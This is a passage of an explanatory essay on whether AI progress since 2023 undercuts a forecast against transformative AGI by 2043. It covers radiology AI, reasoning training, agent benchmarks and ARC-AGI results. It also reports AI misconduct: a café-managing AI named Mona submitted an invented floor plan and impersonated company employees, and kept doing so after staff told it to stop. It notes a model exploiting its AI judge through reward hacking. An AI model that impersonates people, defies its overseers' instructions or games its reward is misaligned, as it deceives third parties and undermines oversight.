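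If the 36% figure is right, and AI did all the reading while the other work still grew with the number of scans, each radiologist could handle 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56, times as many scans. A 56% rise in scans would then keep everyone employed. Such a rise is plausible, since imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with digital systems that made radiologists much faster. Doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. Emergency doctors also order them to save time or to protect themselves from lawsuits, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026).

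Law and insurance also limit the use of AI. The FDA sets a low standard for tools that assist a doctor, who must still read the scan and sign the report. Tools that work alone must meet a much higher standard, and a developer who retrains an approved model needs a new approval. Many American malpractice policies now exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, because one software fault could harm many patients. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few tools that may work without a doctor. It may be used only on adults not previously diagnosed with such damage, it must reject poor images, and its maker covers the clinic's liability for the software's errors.

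Some of these rules exist because of a limit in learning. The FDA wants proof that an autonomous tool will decline any scan outside its competence, and the models in RadLE did this badly. Radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* that even software more reliable than a doctor on average will make some mistakes a human would not. As long as nobody can predict which cases those are, a doctor has to check every case, and much of the saving disappears. A model that reliably flagged the scans it couldn't handle would make the rules easier to change, though it wouldn't change them by itself.

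Only the limits in learning are relevant to whether algorithms are missing: the drop in performance at new hospitals, the rare conditions and the misplaced confidence. The vacancies and salaries are almost no evidence on that question. Every obstacle, including insurance contracts, affects whether AI will do nearly all of a radiologist's work by 2043. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already have a separate step for regulation, which they give a 70% chance of going well. Also lowering the estimate for algorithms because hospitals still employ radiologists partly counts the same obstacle twice.

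## Language models: from GPT-4 to agents that work for hours

In 2023, GPT-4 could attempt almost any task that involved text, unlike radiology software, which does one narrow job well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders credited GPT-4 and related models with impressive recall and creativity, and with "what looks like understanding", but judged them "woefully unreliable". The models invented facts, which researchers call hallucination, and didn't dependably follow instructions or behave as their developers intended. The paper's example was a chatbot for people with eating disorders.

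Nobody had solved these problems by 2023, so the paper warned against being nearly certain that somebody soon would. Since then, language models have become agents, which pursue a goal through a long series of actions such as editing files, running code and sending messages. The models also grew larger, but the biggest change was in how developers train them.

### Training on answers that a program can check

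A model of GPT-4's generation first learned to predict text. Developers then trained it to give the kind of answer that people rated highly. Ratings are slow to collect, and people can prefer a wrong answer because it reads well. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs the model's code against tests.

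OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was among the first models that a company trained this way on a large scale. The best public description came four months later from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers started with a base model, a network that had only learned to predict text, in this case 14.8 trillion words and word fragments from web pages and e-books. They trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. One training step went like this:

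1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Each answer consisted of reasoning, as long as the model made it up to a generous limit, followed by a final result in a fixed format.
2. A checking program gave each answer a reward of 1 if the result was right and 0 if it was wrong. A smaller matter, whether the answer kept to the format, earned a separate reward.
3. The training program compared each reward r with the other 15 for the same question and calculated the answer's advantage, A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.
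4. It then adjusted the weights so that the words in answers with a positive A became more likely and the words in answers with a negative A less likely. A cap on each change, and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, kept the training stable.

Suppose one question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Four of the 16 answers are 400, which is right. The other twelve are 301, because they subtract the multiples of 10 twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all 16 had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from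 the question.

Training reinforces every word of a right answer equally, including the useless ones, because the checker doesn't indicate which lines of the reasoning were good. Over many questions, the effects on useless words average out, while habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking whether a number has been subtracted twice, grow stronger.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million answers. Its first-attempt success rate on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers also grew much longer. It began to recheck its work and try other approaches, often after the word "wait", although nobody had programmed or directly rewarded this behavior.

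The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added examples in a conversational style and further rounds of training. DeepSeek warns that the resulting lively, first-person reasoning mostly reflects its engineers' choices and doesn't show human-like intelligence.

### Whether the base model could already do it

AlphaZero learned from scratch and found strategies that no person had shown it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning also gives language models new abilities or only makes them use old ones more reliably.

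They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will probably appear unable to solve it if given one attempt, but with 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows how a small model, with 7 billion weights, scored over the course of one of the team's training runs on mathematics problems that the team had kept out of training.

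| Training steps | Solved at the first attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's first-attempt score, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. On 30 AIME problems, the same base model solved 23 at least once. A version from a different training run solved 19, all of them among the 23.

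AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so with enough attempts a model can guess some correctly. The team therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. Excluding one unclear case, five of six problems had at least one sound solution. The results were similar in coding, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training shifts a model towards solutions it would occasionally have found anyway. This is plausible because the training step gives the model nothing to learn from when it always gets a question wrong. Distillation, which means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

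The evidence for shrinkage is weaker than that for the first-attempt gains. In the same paper, three of six training algorithms left the model scoring very slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, between 69.2% and 69.7%. The training run in the table also used a far smaller model than R1-Zero's and produced fewer than a tenth as many answers. The team leaves open whether much more training would change the result.

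Later studies disagree about what the shrinkage means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during training but lost the ability to solve other problems, which hid the gain in the overall score. When the training used only the problems with the lowest success rates, the score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's. The paper attributes the usual decline to training too much on problems that the model can already solve.

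*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees that training can destroy abilities and traces the loss to problems the base model rarely solves. If one answer in a hundred is right, a group of 16 answers contains no right one 85% of the time, so the model may settle on a wrong approach before a right one turns up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that choosing and ordering problems better can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

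This evidence leaves out the largest models. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) used models with 3 and 7 billion weights because of hardware limits, while R1 has 671 billion. This kind of training seems mainly to make existing skills reliable and to add some new ones when developers choose the problems well.

### A breakthrough made of old parts

Even if the training adds no new skills, it makes the model useful to people who have no way to check its answers. A base model that gets one answer in 256 right is useful only to somebody who can tell which one it is, while the trained model usually gives the right answer first.

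The difference grows when a task has several steps. If a task consisted of ten problems in a row, each as hard as an AIME question, and one mistake spoiled the result, the base model, at 15.6% per problem, would succeed about once in 117 million attempts. R1-Zero, at 77.9%, would succeed about once in 12. The base model could "already" do the task in principle, but seeing it succeed would take an unrealistic amount of computation.

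The techniques were not new, and even DeepSeek's training algorithm simplifies one from 2017. Much of the model's ability also came from pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, and even some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Without that pre-training, the model would almost never have produced a right answer for reinforcement learning to reward.

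Even so, reasoning training probably meets the definition of a breakthrough, unless a much larger model trained without it would have done as well at a realistic cost. It is a new method within deep learning, and it arrived about a year and a half after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that something was missing. It is not the general method they described, because it needs a way to check the model's answers.

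### Agents arrive without the expected inventions

For about a year after o1, better reasoning didn't produce agents that people wanted to use. In the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on July 3, 2026, Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 most people found agents too unreliable for real work. People in the industry were discussing what agents would need before they could do it, such as the ability to keep learning on the job or some other major change of architecture.

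Two months later, tens of thousands of programmers were handing whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. As far as Wiblin could tell, there had been "literally no progress" on any of the supposed blockers. He attributes the change to more data, computation and reinforcement learning, which reduced the models' mistakes at each step until delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it.

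A gradual improvement can have such a sudden effect because errors compound. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes 37% of its tasks. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. So an agent can go from unreliable to useful without a new algorithm.

This is strong evidence against the idea that reducing unreliability in general required another invention. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because the companies had concentrated their training on coding.

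### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

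Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as t increases, and h, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model may need far less time than the person.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Wiblin reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

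METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, which requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Few of METR's tasks are long enough for the best models to fail at, so the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. Longer tasks are expensive to make because a skilled person has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

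Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. METR publishes an 80% horizon too, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) finds that it doubles about every 4.2 months. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If it were a fifth as long, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours. If the same curve held up to 99%, the model's 99% horizon would be less than five minutes. Raising that to 16 hours would take almost eight doublings, or about two and a half years at the recent pace.

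Repeated attempts only partly make up for this. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the middle group, but somebody still has to do the tasks the model never completes.

He adds that the people METR timed were new to the software they worked on. An employee who knows the software well might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks, so the models would compare less well with the staff they might replace.

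Cost has been less of a problem than many expected. Models now write hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than they did a few years ago, largely because people give them bigger tasks. Yet according to Wiblin, an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that completing METR's tasks with AI still costs around 3% of what a person would charge. Transformative AGI has to cost no more than a human, and models seem to be well below that limit for this kind of work, though this is one analysis of one set of tasks.

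### A café, a shop and a month of office work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear goals. OpenAI's GDPval test is somewhat closer to real work, with realistic computer tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years of experience. In September 2025 the best models beat the human professionals about 40% of the time. By mid-2026 graders preferred the human's work to that of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, less than 5% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people did the original grading and AI models did the later grading. GDPval's tasks also come with clear instructions, which somebody in a real office has to work out first.

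AA-Briefcase, a newer test, leaves more of this to the model. The model must do a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, starting from thousands of disorganised files and competing demands from colleagues. Fable 5 scored highest but met every requirement in only about 3% of the tasks.

In the most realistic trials, the company Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of two businesses. In Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona hired two baristas for a café, arranged its electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. The café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. But Mona sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and once bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. It submitted an invented floor plan for the outdoor tables. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and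 after staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. Within two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

The San Francisco shop's funds fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, and most of the money went to rent. Its AI manager, Luna, handled daily business fairly well but did almost no strategic planning.

The losses are weak evidence by themselves. Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by people also fail, and nobody ran a matching café with a human manager. The errors are better evidence, because a competent manager might misjudge demand for pastries but would notice that there is no stove, and would stop impersonating colleagues after being told once.

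In the AI Village, models work together on real-world projects. Over a year or two, they raised about $2,000 for charity and organized a park event with 23 guests, among other modest results. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing without human help, while the main problem with newer ones is that they spend too long planning. Performance on such work is therefore rising from a very low level, but no test shows whether the gap between it and performance on coding is growing or shrinking. Stronger models have come out since these results.

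### Why guessing pays

Mona's floor plan shows that models still hallucinated after they learned to reason. The reward partly explains this. R1-Zero got 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. This kind of training therefore favours guessing, even when the guess is very unlikely to be right.

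Developers can change the scoring rule. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds one half. The second version of the radiology test RadLE has a similar scoring rule. Such a rule needs no new algorithm, but someone has to know the right answer. That is easy for a competition problem, but an application to the police may contain dozens of small claims that no answer key covers.

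Reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the finished R1 answered 30.1% correctly, almost the same as R1-Zero. A search engine helps with such questions, but R1 couldn't use one. The café's floor plan would have had to come from someone who had measured the room.

### Why checkable work improves fastest

METR and others have observed that the best predictor of progress in a skill is how often and how clearly a learner finds out whether it is succeeding, which Wiblin calls feedback density. R1-Zero's training shows why, because a program marked the model's 5.3 million answers during the run. A person spending one minute on each answer would have needed about 44 working years.

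A café manager's decisions take weeks or months to show their effects, and by then the weather, a new competitor and many other decisions have also affected the takings. The reward is therefore little help in working out which decision was good. R1-Zero's training tried 16 answers to each question, but no one can return the café to its state on the first of the month and try 15 other plans.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated part of this with the example of an AI chef that must bake a hundred soufflés one after another and can't do it faster than a person. They suggested that many copies of an AI might practise at once and share what they learn, though they would learn less from each soufflé because the whole batch would come from the same recipe. Reasoning training works this way, with 512 answers for each round of improvement. It costs little because the answers are text, whereas applying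 the same approach to cafés would require hundreds of cafés.

Another solution is to have an AI model judge the answers. DeepSeek did this for general requests, where no program could check the answer. Its engineers took care to stop the judge from rewarding length alone, but they still used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. With longer training, the model being trained learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking. Even in mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs, which are hard to mark automatically.

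*DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will overtake people at any task whose results a program can reliably check, however hard it is for people, and that progress on other tasks will be slower. Results since then fit this prediction well.

### Whether the skill spreads

Models would not need a checker for every job if training on checkable problems also made them better at other work. Wiblin lists the strength of this spillover as one of the main unknowns in forecasting AGI, and says the companies have published little about it.

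DeepSeek's results at successive training stages give a rough early measurement of spillover from reasoning to everyday requests. For that model, spillover was weak and direct training worked much better. A stage that consisted mostly of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to everyday requests, only from 50% to 56%. On ArenaHard, a similar test, the score fell from 77% to 73%. In the last stage, which added rewards for general helpfulness, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62% to 88%.

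A more encouraging result came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, it was a general language model and used no mathematical software. A proof is harder to check than a number, so this may be a case of spillover, although OpenAI could also have trained the model on proofs. Either way, mathematics is much closer than running a café to the problems that developers train on.

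### The price of a practice environment

How well AI agents handle edge cases, the first of the three tests, depends on the work. Coding agents cope with a wide range of unexpected problems, though they still never succeed at some tasks. The AI café manager did much worse than a competent person would have.

Measured by engineering time, AI progress in software engineering was faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have expected. In early 2025, DeepSeek admitted that R1 was hardly better than its predecessor at software engineering, because the tests took too long to run for large-scale reinforcement learning. By the end of that year, another company's agents were doing such work for hours at a time. This advance took developers months, whereas driving had taken more than a decade.

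It is harder to judge whether current methods depend on task-specific data or simulators. Pre-training uses general text, and DeepSeek's set of checkable reasoning questions was small, at roughly 80,000. But a set of automatically checked problems, or a virtual office where an agent can practise, serves the same purpose as a simulator. If these environments count as simulators, current methods still depend on them.

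The key factor is then how much labour each new environment takes. Some of this work is already automated. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had an older model write programs that generated new tests. It then ran solutions people had submitted to the contests, keeping only the tests that correct solutions passed and that caught incorrect ones. Few occupations have a similar archive of correct and incorrect attempts.

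A business can be simulated too, but Vending-Bench 2 shows how the simulation can mislead. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. The best models now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, while the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. But the winning strategy is to talk suppliers into almost giving away their goods and to sell only high-margin items, such as family-sized bags of crisps. A model that practised there until it matched the best human players would have learned a lot about the simulator's errors. Removing those errors would require a realistic model of how suppliers and customers behave, which is difficult in the same way that modelling pedestrians is difficult for driving simulators.

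If AI can cheaply build realistic training environments for thousands of occupations, or if spillover makes most of them unnecessary, the training methods of 2026 may be enough for a large share of office work. If neither happens, developers will have to keep automating one kind of work at a time, which is too slow to meet the 2043 deadline. It would be good evidence for spillover if a model that had never practised shopkeeping ran a shop at a steady profit.

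## ARC-AGI: learning unseen puzzles from a few examples

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure directly the kind of learning that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AI lacks, by giving a system puzzles it has never seen and only a few examples to learn from. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests.

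### Skill, and how cheaply a system acquires it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks such as board games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, and the score then reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. He proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In much simplified form, each task a system masters earns it

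difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a wide range of tasks. The numerator is large when the solution is far from anything the system knew before. A person who reached AlphaZero's strength after 50,000 games, instead of its 44 million, would have the same skill but would have needed about a thousandth of the experience.

This is sample efficiency adjusted for the learner's prior knowledge, such as what a teenager knows about the world before the first driving lesson.

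A fair comparison between people and machines therefore needs tasks where both start with about the same knowledge. The puzzles in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) draw only on knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. They contain no words or cultural symbols.

### One puzzle in words

*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the puzzles as visual analogies. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. A simple puzzle might have these three pairs:

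1. A blue bar of three cells lies above a blue bar of five. The five-cell bar turns red.
2. A blue bar of four cells lies above a blue bar of two. The four-cell bar turns red.
3. A blue bar of three cells lies beside a blue two-by-two square. The square turns red.

After the first pair, the rule could be to recolour the lower shape, the longest shape or the shape with the most cells. The second pair rules out the lower shape. The third rules out the longest, because the bar is longer than the square. If the new grid contains a four-cell bar and a two-by-three rectangle, the rectangle should turn red.

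Memorised answers don't help, because the next puzzle has a different rule. Three examples are also far too few to train a network from scratch in the usual way.

### From grids to games

People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle in the first version, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. For example, the colour of a frame might determine whether the shape inside it is rotated or reflected. These puzzles take people about five minutes.

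ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games on a 64-by-64 screen. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. The player has to try the controls, watch what changes, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

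The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. For each completed level, it is roughly

(actions a person needs ÷ actions the AI needs)²

and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. An AI that finished only that level, with five times as many actions as a person, would score 1/25 of 1/15, or 0.27%. Very low scores on this test therefore don't mean that a model did nothing at all.

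The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So each game can be solved without training, but a typical person doesn't solve them all. The human action count comes from the people who completed the level, which makes it a fairly demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

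### The scores

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first contest | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, before release | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, as released | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best model | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
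| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first version held out for five years, the second for about a year and a half, and the third for about six months.

Costs have fallen too. The foundation estimated that o3's score of 87.5% cost around $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle. The games are still expensive to run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. Human testers were paid about $13 per game they tried. Transformative AGI has to work at roughly human cost, and Astra costs more than 30 times that on this test, though another fall like the one after o3 would more than close the gap.

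OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. The results it promoted were for professional work such as spreadsheets and legal assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### How the gains were made

The 2020 winner used almost no learning. It tried huge numbers of combinations of simple, hand-written grid operations, such as "rotate" and "fill", until one reproduced all the examples. This works as long as the rule is a short combination of those operations.

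Making language models larger hardly helped. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, after an enormous increase in computation and data. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the latest models without reasoning still did poorly on the first version of the benchmark. This is the closest available substitute for a direct test of whether a larger model without reasoning could have matched the reasoning models, and it suggests that it could not have done so on these puzzles.

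Two techniques raised ARC-AGI scores in 2024. One was test-time training, used by the program that won that year's contest with 53.5%. For each new puzzle, the program copies a trained network and makes many variants of the example pairs by rotating them and swapping colours. It trains the copy briefly on these variants, uses it to solve the puzzle and then discards it. The other was long reasoning, as in o3, where the model writes out a possible rule, checks it against the examples and tries another if the rule fails.

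That cycle of proposing, checking and revising is also useful outside reasoning models, because the examples in a puzzle immediately show whether a guess is wrong. One entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* builds the cycle around an ordinary model, with separate steps for reasoning, validating and refining.

It also works in very small networks. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million weights, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. The network keeps a draft answer y and a list of numbers z that serves as working notes. With x as the puzzle, it repeats two updates:

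z ← f(x, y, z), several times in a row

y ← f(y, z), once

Here f is the same two-layer network both times. The model passes its draft through these two layers repeatedly, instead of having many layers, and is trained to improve the draft. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% in the second. A predecessor nearly four times as large, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had two parts running at different speeds, supposedly like the brain. When the foundation tested that model's components, it found that performance depended heavily on the repeated refinement and little on the two-part design.

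So this kind of rule-finding doesn't need a giant network. But the small models train on example pairs from the same puzzles they will be tested on, using about a thousand rotated and recoloured versions of each puzzle. They also can't do anything except solve puzzles of this kind.

The team that won the 2025 contest generated large numbers of artificial practice puzzles, trained a model with 4 billion weights on them and added test-time training. The model scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for about 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

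Search without neural networks has also improved since 2020. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that their program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. When they combined the program with the 2025 winner, the two systems together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. If that holds up, the program finds some rules that the winner's neural network misses.

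In the games, too, the early leaders mostly relied on search. The winner of a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% with a small network trained to predict which actions would change the screen, so that it wasted fewer of them. More recent systems write programs. The entry that won ARC Prize's first milestone award in mid-2026 is a small open model that treats each game as a coding problem and runs Python to work on it. In *Schema* (2026), an agent similarly works out an unknown game by building a program that describes it.

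Astra invented a shorthand for its own notes. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He is right that Astra uses symbols, but no engineer wrote the notation for the games, and a network that learns to use symbols is still a deep learning system.

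### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A language model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model each screen, passes the model's moves to the game and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple and the same for every company's model.

In July 2026 OpenAI found out why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly with this harness. The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning afterwards, so Sol had to work out the game afresh every turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each. OpenAI changed both settings, so that Sol kept its reasoning and the system summarised the record when it grew too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%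 to 38.3%. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the OpenAI analysis, is apparently the same Ted Sanders who wrote the 2023 paper with Allyn-Feuer.

The foundation then tested Astra both ways. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that kept Astra's reasoning and summarised long records. The second run was also cheaper, at $18,817. Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning setting was "none" (TNW, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

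Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those figures come from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

The 99.9%, though, is probably the better guide to whether current methods can learn an unfamiliar game, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier and the memory features contain no hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the second harness as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, since a rival's model can't use OpenAI's memory system but anyone who builds on Astra can.

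Researchers at Duke University, however, built a harness with particular games in mind, after seeing three of the public ones. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on a different game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied part of the intelligence through the harness, and that part didn't transfer to the other game.

### Learning or practice

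These results may show the ability Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said was missing, learning a task from a handful of examples without a giant dataset for it, or may reflect heavy practice on a known kind of puzzle.

There is strong evidence that models had practised for the first two versions. OpenAI told the foundation that the o3 it tested had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. The foundation later tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids written as digits, without mentioning ARC or explaining which colour each digit stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. Developers can also have a model invent millions of new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened, on purpose or by accident.

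The drop in scores with each new version supports the same conclusion. A few months after o3's success on the first version, leading models scored near the bottom of the scale on the second, and the models that did well on the second scored under 1% on the third. The deletion of the models' reasoning explains some of the last drop. But even if better memory had tripled Claude Opus 4.6's score, as it did Sol's, the result would have been only 1.5%, so little of what the models had learned about grids carried over to the third version's games.

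Practice explains less of Astra's result. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the 25 public ones, so practice could teach Astra useful habits, such as trying each key once, but Astra had to learn how each private game worked while playing it. ARC Prize reports that with the better memory, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once AI could finish the games.

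Some doubt remains because testing a model through a company's servers carries a small risk of leaking the games, and because, as Marcus complains, outsiders know little about how Astra works. Most plausibly, Astra has practised exploring unfamiliar games in general and does learn each new one from few actions. People who have played many video games also pick up new ones faster.

That would be a real advance in sample efficiency, achieved within deep learning, about three years after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. It falls short in two ways of the general method they described. Practice is easy to provide only because a computer can generate the puzzles and check the answers, which it can't do for most jobs. The games also have rules that never change, actions that always have the same result in the same situation, and a definite way to win.

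*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to the first version of ARC and asks whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related puzzles. A stronger check would be a test in a wholly new format, with each model's ordinary memory switched on from the first day, before anyone has had time to practise. A high score then would be much harder to attribute to practice than one six months later.

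### Chollet's view in 2026

Chollet's old remarks still circulate as if they were new. On October 3, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet said this on a podcast in June 2024, six months before OpenAI announced o3.

He gave his more recent position in *ARC-AGI-3* (April 20, 2026), a paper he wrote with the rest of the foundation's team. They say that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt to new problems, and they expect AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. But they argue that the models can automate a field only if the underlying network already contains a lot of knowledge about it and a program can check the answers exactly. They claim that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way.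 That seems overstated, since a brilliant lawyer can't reason her way through an engine repair without learning something about engines, though she needs far less material to learn from than a model does. Because collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, they expect automation to spread field by field, wherever the investment pays. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this would be too slow for transformative AGI by 2043.

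Astra's result came five months later. In an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

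## Learning on the job

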